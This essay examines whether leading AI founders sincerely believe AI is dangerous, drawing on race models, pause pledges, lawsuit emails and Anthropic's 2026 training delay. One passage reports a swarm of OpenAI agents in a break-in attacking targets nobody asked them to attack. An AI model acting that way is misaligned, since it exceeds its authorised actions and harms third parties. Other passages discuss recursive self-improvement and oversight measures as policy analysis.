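The race explains why a company already in it might keep going, but founders need a further argument for having joined. That argument is that several groups were going to build powerful AI anyway, some of them careless, so a careful group should try to build it first.

This argument has a condition. Let q be how much a careful company's entry raises the chance that a careful company leads, and let s be the risk added because an extra competitor makes everyone go faster. Joining reduces the danger only if:

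**q × (risk under a careless leader − risk under a careful one) > s**

Suppose entry raises the chance of a careful leader by 20 percentage points, and the risk of catastrophe is 25% under a careless leader and 15% under a careful one. Entry then lowers the risk by two percentage points (0.2 × 10). That is a large benefit, but a modest speed-up could cancel it. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could "greatly reduce the risk", if developers used the time well. If two extra years lowered the risk by ten percentage points, each month would lower it by about 0.4 points, and a company that brought superintelligence forward by five months would offset the whole benefit of its carefulness.

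The calculation also assumes that the company is more careful than its rivals. Herbst writes that each chief executive "thinks he's the safe pair of hands", but they can't all be safer than the others. A founder who sees a 60% chance that his company is safer than its rivals, and a 40% chance that it is no safer, should cut the benefit from 2 points to 1.2.

Amodei accepts something like this condition. In the November sequel to his essay, he justified Anthropic by arguing that it could reduce overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn’t exist". But he relies less on Anthropic winning than on what he calls a race to the top, in which one company's good practices spread to its rivals. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

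That influence can matter more than the chance of leading. Suppose nobody else is careful, and the newcomer's example lowers the risk under a careless leader from 25% to 22%. The overall risk then falls from 25% to 20.6% (0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 22), a benefit of 4.4 points instead of 2. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company can raise its rivals' standards from second place, and that by racing to superintelligence Anthropic induces others to race too. Amodei concedes most of this, saying that a company in second place has some influence, though less than the leader, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". So his argument makes a good case for having a careful company near the frontier, but a much weaker case for advancing the frontier.

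### Promises to stop

A founder who races only because others do should be willing to promise "I will stop if you do", and to keep that promise. OpenAI went further in its 2018 charter, promising that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists the clause among the ways OpenAI had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

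By 2026 a rival had arguably come close to that trigger. Amodei had given roughly even odds of powerful AI within one to three years, and his definition of it is more demanding than the charter's definition of AGI. The promise was still on OpenAI's website in June, but OpenAI kept competing. It can say that Anthropic isn't ahead or isn't value-aligned, because the charter leaves both judgements to OpenAI. The promise was easy to make and easy to avoid carrying out, so it is weak evidence of fear, and OpenAI's failure to act on it is weak evidence of bad faith.

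Anthropic made a more definite promise, then weakened it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required it to pause training if its safety measures couldn't keep up with its models, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly. The October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to consider lowering its safeguards if another developer passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if competitors didn't. Time magazine reported that under the new policy the company would delay development if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told the magazine that stopping while competitors went ahead wouldn't help anyone.

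Kaplan's reasoning matches the table, where the worst result for a company is to be careful alone. But Anthropic also had rivals in 2023, when the stricter promise helped it present itself as the responsible company. Its defenders can say that Anthropic hoped others would copy the pledge, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar frameworks within a year. That hope would justify trying the promise and then giving it up. Still, Anthropic recognised the flaw in the promise when keeping it was starting to put the company at a disadvantage.

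We can at least draw a prediction from the new policy, because it makes slowing down depend on being in the lead. By September 2026 the political communication scholar David Karpf thought Anthropic was winning the race, and Amodei's published odds of catastrophe are hard to call insignificant. If Karpf was right and those odds are significant, Anthropic had met both of its conditions for a delay.

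Asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too, Hassabis said he thought so. Amodei said he would prefer Hassabis's slower timetable but couldn't adopt it, because America's adversaries were building the same technology and nobody could enforce an agreement with them. He said that if the United States stopped selling them chips, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident the two of them could work that out. We would expect these answers from someone who fears AI but keeps building it because of competition. Neither man's answer commits him to anything until the condition is met, though Amodei has at least campaigned for the chip controls that would help to meet it.

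Musk's record is harder to interpret. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. He had incorporated xAI thirteen days before the letter appeared. A pause would have held back OpenAI but barely affected xAI, which had no model yet. Musk said that July that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that this wasn't realistic, so he would try to build it in a good way. That position is coherent, but someone who only wanted time to catch up would say the same thing, so his signature is hardly evidence of what he believes.

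By the summer of 2026, people inside the companies were asking for tools to make an agreement work. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, said that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Pachocki of OpenAI and Kaplan of Anthropic both signed, and according to Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, both companies endorsed it. A company that wanted to race for its own sake had little reason to support such tools, though supporting their development does not commit a company to using them.

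### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September 2026, a few days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his essay saying that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face break-in had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

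He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside experts ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

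Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. That step doesn't slow anyone down, and Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The limits on speed come with the second step, which needs the other companies and may also need the government, since competition law restricts what rivals may agree between themselves. A critic could say that Anthropic had volunteered for the easiest part, but it would also be a sensible place to start for a company that feared the race and couldn't bind its rivals. In June Anthropic had said it would expect to slow down if others did and everyone could verify it, and evaluators would do the verifying.

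Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the evaluators will be independent. Supervisors work inside banks because the government requires them to, whereas Anthropic can send its evaluators away. He expects that outsiders who sit beside Anthropic's staff, do the same work and earn a fraction of the pay will eventually apply for jobs there. If he is right, rivals couldn't rely on what the evaluators told them, and the first step wouldn't make the second easier.

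Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported the same day that Altman and Musk supported Amodei. Murphy counted three chief executives as calling for a slowdown but did not include Hassabis, who had given his conditional yes in January. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI shouldn't train or release a model without a credible case that people could control it, and called for common standards across the industry.

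Three days after Musk backed the call, Fortune reported that he was living in a trailer to oversee xAI's biggest expansion yet. Expanding in the meantime is consistent with supporting a slowdown only if everyone joins. But he was behind and catching up, so we would again expect this kind of support even if he wasn't afraid.

Anthropic's own follow-up looked worse. Within a week of the essay, a Reuters report in the Straits Times, *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), cited three sources who said Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September. Astra already accounted for about 13% of the business AI spending tracked by Ramp, an expenses company, compared with about 8% for Claude Fable, and some investors were reconsidering whether Anthropic still led. The sources didn't say that Anthropic would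 skip any tests or bring forward a planned release date, and one said the company was still evaluating the model's safety. Anthropic declined to comment.

The report closely fits the race model, because a lead that had looked comfortable in the summer was shrinking and the company considered responding with a release. It fits the essay badly, but Amodei had asked for everyone to slow down together, and nobody had yet done so. Continuing at full speed after his rivals had slowed would count heavily against him.

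OpenAI followed Anthropic's first step two months later, on 16 November, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The pilot's rules cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which partly answers Karpf's worry about evaluators angling for jobs. This is the best recent example of Amodei's race to the top, since a rival copied a safety practice that Anthropic had adopted alone. But Amodei notes that the White House had by then recommended similar steps to the whole industry, so OpenAI may have been responding to the government instead.

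At the end of November the two companies moved closer to discussing real limits. Amodei proposed that a federal law include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic was delaying a model and that its shares had risen on the news. Constantin reported that Altman and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence, which would need agreement among the companies and safeguards before each step up. In the same proposal, they called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

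Both companies are now asking for rules that would bind them as well as their rivals, as a frightened company would in the two-company game. They may not have long to agree on any. In a race that lasts years, each company can slow down a little, see whether the other follows, and speed up again if it doesn't. This stops working near the end, when one more burst of speed might win everything. A founder who thinks takeoff is close and decisive therefore has the least reason to trust an agreement, despite having the most to gain from one. Some people in the industry seem to take the possibility of a decisive win seriously. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that in October Altman told his staff about three proposals the industry had discussed, including one in which a single company "melts everyone else’s GPUs", meaning the chips its rivals depend on.

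### Does rivalry excuse everything?

Critics object that a founder can justify anything by pointing to rivals. He can say he has to raise money because they are raising it, release a model because they have released theirs, and drop a safety pledge because they never made one. Karpf makes a milder version of this complaint. He believes Amodei is sincere, though he doesn't say the same of Altman or Musk. But he thinks Amodei's concern about AI "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", and points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay going public.

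But competition can't explain conduct that wouldn't have put a company at a disadvantage to its rivals, such as OpenAI's opposition to California's two safety bills. SB 1047 would have applied to Google, Meta and Anthropic as well, so OpenAI would have lost no ground by supporting it. In the table's terms, the bill would have moved everyone from 56 towards 72. OpenAI could have objected that it wouldn't bind Chinese companies, but argued for federal rules instead. Competition is therefore a reasonable defence of OpenAI's spending and product releases, but not of its lobbying. Anthropic's eventual support for both bills fits that defence better.

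The other objection is that the people complaining about the race created most of it. Musk, Altman and Sutskever helped to found OpenAI partly so that Google wouldn't control AGI alone. People who had left OpenAI then started Anthropic, xAI and SSI. The founders could argue each time that the existing companies weren't safe enough, but each new company also added a competitor. Under the assumptions that gave a 50% chance of disaster with two teams, going from two teams to five raises that chance by 30 percentage points. In the earlier example, one careful entrant could expect to lower the risk by only two points.

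Founders can fairly answer that a count of companies exaggerates the harm. A researcher who left OpenAI for Anthropic weakened one competitor as much as he strengthened the other. Some of the money would have gone into AI anyway, though probably not all, since each new company gave investors another chance to back a winner. The decision to enter the race is also separate from the decision to stay in it. Someone might think that founding Anthropic in 2021 made the race worse, but that closing it in 2026 would leave the field to less careful people without slowing the race much.

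That answer works best for a company that isn't in front. If SSI closed tomorrow, the best models would improve at the same rate. If the leader slows down, the frontier slows too, at least until the next company catches up, and the leader can use part of its lead to work on safety without losing first place. Amodei would reply that leading gives Anthropic more power to raise the other companies' safety standards. But that power is only useful if Anthropic sometimes uses its lead to do things its rivals wouldn't have done, including going more slowly than it could.

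## What did the founders say before they had companies, and in private?

The founders who warn about AI today also sell it, so we can't take their public statements at face value. Ten or fifteen years ago they had much less to sell. Several weren't running an AI company, and one didn't work in the technology industry. They have also written emails and notes that they didn't expect strangers to read. A founder who invented his fears to raise money should have said something different back then or in private. If he said the same things, he probably isn't lying, though he may hold the belief because it suits him, or not act on it.

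### Amodei before Anthropic

On 27 October 2013 Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, joined a long argument about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was already trying to stop superintelligence from destroying the world. The other participants were Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science. MIRI (2014) recorded the conversation and edited the transcript before publishing it, partly to protect the participants' privacy, so it isn't quite a record of what they would say in private.

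Alexander cites this meeting as proof that Amodei worried about superintelligence destroying humanity long before he had a company. The transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, supports only the weaker claim that Amodei took the possibility seriously enough to spend hours discussing it. He spent most of those hours doubting MIRI's account of how it would happen. Yudkowsky described an AI that learns to make people happy by making them smile, then becomes powerful and covers the world in smiley faces. Amodei found this implausible, because an AI clever enough to make people smile would need to understand in detail why they smile. He suggested that many potentially world-ending AIs would first make mistakes that stopped them from being a threat. He also does not seem to have been predicting imminent takeoff, since he guessed in passing that Google might take 10 or 20 years to match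 human vision.

By July 2017 Dario Amodei was working on safety at OpenAI, then a nonprofit with about 55 staff. Wiblin (2017) interviewed him that year in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, an episode of a podcast for people who want to do good with their careers. Amodei said that AGI would definitely arrive eventually, and that he saw no reason in principle why it couldn't destroy humanity. He rejected MIRI's view that this was the likely outcome and called it a "tail risk". He thought there was maybe a better than even chance that the way to make AI safe would become clear as AGI approached. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if smoke usually comes from something harmless, like a barbecue.

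Amodei had a motive to exaggerate the danger in that interview, because his safety team had two members and wanted more. But if he had been exaggerating, he would have described it as more than a tail risk. He also said he had "no interest in getting rich from AGI", since AGI would change what money meant, but this was easy to say while he worked for a nonprofit that had no shares to give him.

The same month, Amodei talked to the programmer Jeff Kaufman (2017), who summarised the discussion in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*. Amodei mainly worried that researchers were getting better at making machines predict and act, but had little practice at giving them complicated goals. He thought they could catch up if AGI took a long time, but that the risk would be much higher if it came soon because existing methods only needed scaling up.

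AI has since developed largely by scaling up, so Amodei's greater alarm in 2026 follows from something he said nine years earlier, before he owned any part of an AI company. This is some of the best evidence that he means what he says, because a founder who invented fears as he needed them would be unlikely to have said in advance what should increase them.

Amodei then led OpenAI's work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, which led much of the industry to scale up its language models. He had told Wiblin that he wasn't trying to slow AI down and that his work might even speed it up a little. He ended up doing a great deal to bring about the situation he had described as more dangerous. His old statements are good evidence that he believed in the danger, but they make his conduct harder to explain, because he can't say he hadn't thought of it.

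### Altman in 2015

In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman ran Y Combinator, a company that invests in start-ups. That month he wrote in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity. He argued that a machine could kill us without hating us, just as we wash bacteria off our hands without hating them. He wrote that surviving the development of such a machine "may not be possible", but said it was hard to have strong opinions about whether it was ten or a hundred years away.

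Altman said superhuman AI was dangerous before he said it was imminent. In 2015 he criticised people who thought it would be very dangerous but took comfort in its being far off, calling this "sloppy, dangerous thinking". Ten years later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he announced that takeoff had started but sounded calm about it.

In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman called on governments to regulate the technology. He ended by thanking the people who had read his drafts, "especially" Amodei. They included Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, who had been at the 2013 meeting. Many of the founders had read Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Altman recommended in his post, and they belonged to a small circle of people who talked to each other about it. Their early warnings are therefore not independent. If five founders warned of extinction in the same few years, that is much weaker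 evidence that the danger is real than five independent warnings would be, though each founder may have been sincere.

That June, Altman told a conference that AI would "probably, most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He was joking, so we shouldn't read too much into it, but his private correspondence from the previous month combined danger and opportunity in much the same way.

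*OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection of messages released by OpenAI and through Musk's lawsuit, includes an email Altman sent to Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman wrote that he had been thinking a lot about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If so, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would be paid as if they had joined a successful start-up.

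Altman's email to Musk made the argument that AI companies now make in public, that someone will build AI anyway, so it had better be them. He was making it in private before he had an AI company to defend, so he can't have invented it later as an excuse. But he was also pitching to Musk, who was rich and had spent the previous year warning about AI. Altman would have known that fear of Google was likely to interest Musk, whether or not he shared that fear himself.

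### Legg and Hassabis

Shane Legg has the longest record. In his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, he wrote that a superintelligent machine would have almost absolute power, and that people might avert disaster if they prepared carefully. In December 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind, he wrote on his blog that for the past ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025.

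In June 2011, when DeepMind was less than a year old, Legg answered questions for the forum LessWrong. He gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028 and called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered disease. When asked how likely humanity was to die out soon after human-level AI arrived, he said, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%."

Legg has stuck to about 2028 ever since. In that time DeepMind sought investors and was bought by Google, and AI grew from a field that few people noticed to the centre of the American economy. If he had picked his forecast to suit his interests, we would expect it to have moved at least once as those interests changed. Someone known for a prediction has a reason not to abandon it, but that doesn't explain why he made it in the 1990s.

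Hassabis left less evidence from this period. In August 2010 he gave a talk at the Singularity Summit on how neuroscience could help to build AGI. He and Legg were looking for money, and at the conference they met the investor Peter Thiel, who became one of DeepMind's first backers. The talk is evidence that Hassabis thought AGI was achievable when most researchers considered the subject disreputable, though he was speaking to one of the few audiences that would fund work on it.

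The best early story about Hassabis's view of AI's dangers comes from a conversation with Musk in 2012, which *Vanity Fair* reported five years later. Musk said that people needed a colony on Mars partly as a refuge in case AI turned on humanity. Hassabis replied that the AI would follow them there. He had evidently thought about the problem and was amused by it rather than frightened.

### Musk and Zuckerberg

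Musk began warning the public about AI in 2014, when he had no AI laboratory and ran Tesla and SpaceX, whose sales the warnings did little to help. In August he wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in October he told an audience at MIT that developing it was like "summoning the demon".

Musk was at least as alarmed in private. In November 2014 a comment under his name appeared on the website Edge and soon vanished. It said there was a risk of something seriously dangerous happening within five years, or ten at most. His spokesman confirmed that Musk had written it but said he hadn't meant it for publication. Several people have described a private quarrel in which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Musk a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of machines. Nothing as dangerous as Musk described had happened by the end of 2024, so he forecast poorly,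 but that doesn't mean he was insincere.

Zuckerberg, by contrast, came to superintelligence late and has never shown much fear of it. He dismissed fear of an AI takeover as hysterical, and a year later, in July 2017, he said in a live video that people who spread doomsday scenarios were "pretty irresponsible". In January 2024 he announced that Meta would build general intelligence. He told The Verge, a technology website, that it was important to say so because many of the best researchers want to work on more ambitious problems. Eighteen months later, while Meta was offering researchers enormous pay packages to join, he wrote that superintelligence was in sight.

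Zuckerberg became more ambitious about AI when he needed to recruit people who shared that ambition, and he more or less said that recruiting was a reason for announcing it. AI had also improved a great deal since 2016, so he could have honestly changed his mind. But his record would look much the same if he had taken up superintelligence because it was useful. Legg's record is very different, because he was making his forecast when it would have put off most employers.

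### What the lawsuit revealed

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying the nonprofit he had helped fund. The case went to trial in April 2026 and made public many emails and notes from OpenAI's early years, as well as depositions.

The emails that OpenAI published in its own defence leave little doubt that its founders expected to build AGI. In July 2017, Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI would have to increase its hardware spending exponentially each year, but that AGI could probably be built for less than $10 billion. AI companies have since spent many times that amount. Sutskever was asking for money, so he had a reason to make the goal sound affordable. But OpenAI had no product at the time and was best known for teaching software to play video games, so a fundraiser who didn't believe in AGI could have pitched a goal that was much easier to sell.

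In December 2018, after leaving OpenAI's board, Musk emailed its leaders that they had no chance of mattering beside Google without far more money. "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it," he wrote, according to Fortune (2024). He also wrote that humanity's future was unfortunately in the hands of Hassabis. He wasn't selling anything, and he seems to have meant it. OpenAI released the email to show that Musk had known it would need investors.

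Brockman's private notes are mostly about money and control. "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" he wrote in September 2017, in an entry quoted by Fortune (2026). He was considering Musk's terms for turning OpenAI into a business, and thought accepting them would "nuke" both the founders' freedom to choose and "the economics". That November, he and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Brockman then wrote that taking the nonprofit from Musk and turning it into a company without him would be wrong and "pretty morally bankrupt". He later testified that becoming a billionaire had been a secondary motive, but "it definitely mattered", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026).

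Critics can fairly use these notes to show that Brockman wanted to be rich. They are much less useful for showing that he didn't believe in AGI. To be worth $1 billion, a founder with a 5% stake needs a company worth $20 billion, and in 2017 OpenAI was a small laboratory that lived on donations. Brockman could hardly have asked himself that question unless he expected its technology to be extraordinarily valuable. (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that he valued his stake at almost $30 billion in May 2026.)

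The notes quoted in court don't show any fear, but that is weak evidence that Brockman felt none. A law professor told Fortune that a donor who dislikes what a charity does with his money generally can't sue unless someone lied to him when he gave it. So Musk's lawyers looked for signs that Brockman had lied about OpenAI staying a nonprofit. They had no reason to quote him on human extinction, and OpenAI's lawyers had little reason to either. The notes are ambiguous even about the subject of the lawsuit. Chat GPT Is Eating the World describes a January 2026 ruling in which the judge said that people could interpret them in several ways, one of which would support Musk's claim.

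In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman raised this report's question about their fellow founders in an email to Musk and Altman. They told Musk that his terms could give him absolute control over AGI, and reminded him that he had helped to start OpenAI because he feared Hassabis might use AGI to become a dictator. They told Altman that they didn't understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive, and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

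This email is strong evidence that Sutskever and Brockman believed in AGI and feared it, at least in the wrong hands. People who thought AGI was a slogan wouldn't have worried about which of them would end up ruling the world with it. The email is also evidence that Altman's closest colleagues, after working with him for almost two years, couldn't tell what he wanted.

### "How do we win?"

In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. It discusses Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer whom Amodei hired in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley gave the executives a presentation on how to avoid a catastrophic arms race, perhaps by forming a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. According to Alexander, Hedley remembers Brockman returning each time to the same questions: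 "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

Hedley was recalling this almost nine years later, and had worked for Amodei, who fell out with Brockman. But his account matches the notes Brockman wrote during the year in question. Brockman seems to have believed in AGI and treated it mainly as a contest. That makes his part in the danger warnings of November 2026 harder to take at face value.

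Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* (2026) discusses what OpenAI's staff called the "countries plan". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, said Brockman wanted to set up a prisoner's dilemma among governments, so that each would feel it had to fund OpenAI in case the others did. Hedley was appalled that the executives were discussing selling perhaps the most destructive technology ever invented, possibly to Vladimir Putin. They raised the idea with at least one potential donor and dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. Brockman says the plan was never serious.

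If Clark and Hedley are right, the plan suggests that OpenAI's leaders expected AI to be powerful enough for governments to fight over, but weren't very frightened of it. Someone who feared a catastrophic arms race wouldn't try to start one to fund his research. The plan is therefore evidence that they believed the imminence claim, or at least that AGI was achievable, and evidence that they didn't believe the danger claim.

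Amodei's own notes suggest the opposite. Before Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, he gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The first was to keep the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safer rival and help it instead. He then discovered that the contract let Microsoft block any merger, and confronted Altman, who denied that the clause existed until Amodei read it aloud. (Altman says he doesn't remember this.) Amodei had little to gain by fighting in private for a promise that would have made his employer give up its lead. But his notes also record a power struggle, and he left the following year to start a competitor.

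In 2023 Sutskever compiled about seventy pages of material on Altman and Brockman for OpenAI's board, and sent it as disappearing messages because he was afraid Altman would find out. He concluded that Altman's behaviour didn't help to create "a safe AGI". He clearly didn't mean outsiders to read this, but the directors' legal duty was to humanity rather than to shareholders, so an appeal to safety was also the argument most likely to persuade them. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the New Yorker's reporters, who describe his and Amodei's memos as an accumulation of alleged deceptions. Most of these concerned Altman's honesty rather than the dangers of AI.

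### When private words are a sales pitch

People also mislead each other in private. Farrow and Marantz report that in the summer of 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China was already running an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI would need billions in public money to keep up. When asked for evidence, he said, "I've heard things." He promised to send one official some evidence but never did. Altman says he doesn't recall putting it quite that way. In an email asking for donations to OpenAI, Brockman had mentioned $100,000 from himself and $10 million from Altman. He testified that he never gave the $100,000 and didn't think Altman had given the $10 million.

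The early warnings also helped OpenAI hire and raise money. It presented itself as the responsible alternative to Google, and programmers took large pay cuts to join. If each of its 55 staff in 2017 had accepted $200,000 a year less than Google would have paid, its sense of mission would have saved it $11 million a year. Musk also gave it nearly $45 million, by OpenAI's count, and other donors, some of whom wanted AI to be safe, gave over $90 million. Altman's 2015 blog posts are better evidence of what he believed than his emails to Musk, because he wrote them before he was asking anyone to join or fund an AI laboratory. After he started asking, we have to discount what he said about danger in private almost as much as what he said in public.

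Mowshowitz thinks that Altman talked the risks up or down depending on which was useful. He also suspects that Altman stayed candid for longer than was good for business, though he admits that the need to keep idealistic staff might also explain this. An employee of one leading company, who claimed to have discussed the question in private with almost everyone relevant, told a journalist around the end of 2023 that the founders' concern was usually genuine. We can't check this account, and employees have reasons to think well of their bosses.

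Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, is a more useful witness because he has no wish to flatter the companies. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, published in September 2026, he argued that nobody has any idea how to build a superintelligence. Yet he also wrote that the more he talked to people connected with OpenAI and Anthropic, the more he believed that commitment to futurist ideas drove much of their irresponsible behaviour, though he allowed that OpenAI's wish to go public may have played a part. Newport may well be wrong about the technology, but that doesn't make him a worse judge of whether the people building it are sincere. He finds their sincerity alarming, because people who think humanity's fate depends on their winning will worry less about the damage they do on the way.

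### Do they still believe it?

A founder may have meant what he said in 2015 and stopped believing it since, so a post that is excellent evidence of what he believed then may be almost no evidence of what he believes now. Suppose 10% of technology investors who feared AI would have published posts like Altman's, compared with 0.5% of those who didn't fear it. The likelihood ratio is 20, so a reader who gave even odds that Altman feared AI in 2015 should raise that to 95%. If 5% of people with such a fear lose it each year, about 57% would still have it after eleven years, and the chance that Altman does would be down to 54%.

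Altman's later remarks don't settle what he believes. He told *The New Yorker*, "My vibes don't match a lot of the traditional A.I.-safety stuff," but insisted that safety was still a priority. When Farrow and Marantz asked to meet OpenAI researchers working on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." OpenAI does have a large team working on how to control its models, so the representative may not have known the term. Seven months later, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it.

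Amodei's record has no comparable gap. He discussed world-ending AI in 2013, called it a tail risk in 2017, fought over OpenAI's charter in 2019 and gave odds of catastrophe in 2023. He became more worried as AI improved, including in years when saying less would have been easier.

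## What have the companies given up because of the danger?

Amodei worried about AI long before he had a company, but a person can worry for years without giving anything up. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that in September 2026 the four biggest AI companies endorsed putting safety ahead of growth "even at a cost". Some of them have since given something up, and a few had done so before. But companies also delay products, turn down contracts and hire security staff for ordinary business reasons. We therefore need to know what the company seemed likely to lose when the founder made each decision, and whether a founder who saw no danger would have made it too.

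### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's listing, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text.) He wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what people intend) and to make its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) harder to steal. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that no particular incident had prompted the decision.

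Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely. Nolan reported that it was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Amodei also promised that for 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic won't use it for research to make future models more capable. He called this waiting period an experiment, and proposed that the law should require 60 to 90 days.

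Amodei described a delay to training, although Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, called it a pause in releasing new models. Anthropic's existing models will stay on sale, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, so the company gives up no revenue now, though it may lose some in 2027 if the next model arrives late. Amodei put more weight on the race with other companies. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he called the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would be half of it.

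The work is extensive. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (2026) reported in *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It was also cleaning its training data, and had begun to check how major new algorithms affect alignment before using them in training. But a company with no fear of extinction would also have reason to do much of this. Stolen weights would give a rival Anthropic's most valuable property, and business customers want AI agents that follow instructions.

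Anthropic had other reasons to slow down. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of its listing, days after a coalition of critics said it was not a safe AI lab. Amodei published the delay alongside a list of laws he wanted, a few weeks before a new Congress was due to meet. In September, Thompson (2026) had suggested in *Frontier Overhangs* that pacing might be sincere but would also give the leading labs useful time to deal with the "overhangs" that their models' rapid progress had created. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that Amodei had been so public about the delay that an employee would probably expose it if it were a sham.

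### Why the share price matters

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after it announced the delay. For a company worth more than $1 trillion, that is a gain of over $70 billion, far more than Anthropic could have earned from selling one model six weeks sooner. This makes the delay weaker evidence that the founders believe AI is dangerous, because if investors reward a company for slowing down, a founder who thinks AI is harmless will slow down too.

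But Amodei didn't know that when he made the decision. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, relays a Reuters report that the shares had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before. Amodei was telling people who had just bought into the largest share sale on record that the next product would be late. If he had thought a 7% rise and a 15% fall equally likely, he would have expected a 4% loss, or $40 billion for every $1 trillion of the company's value. That expected loss is the evidence about his beliefs, even though the shares later rose.

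We can't be sure that the delay caused the rise, either. Nolan reports that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI. Some experts dismissed them, but the rumours could also have moved the shares on Monday morning.

### A few days, or a year

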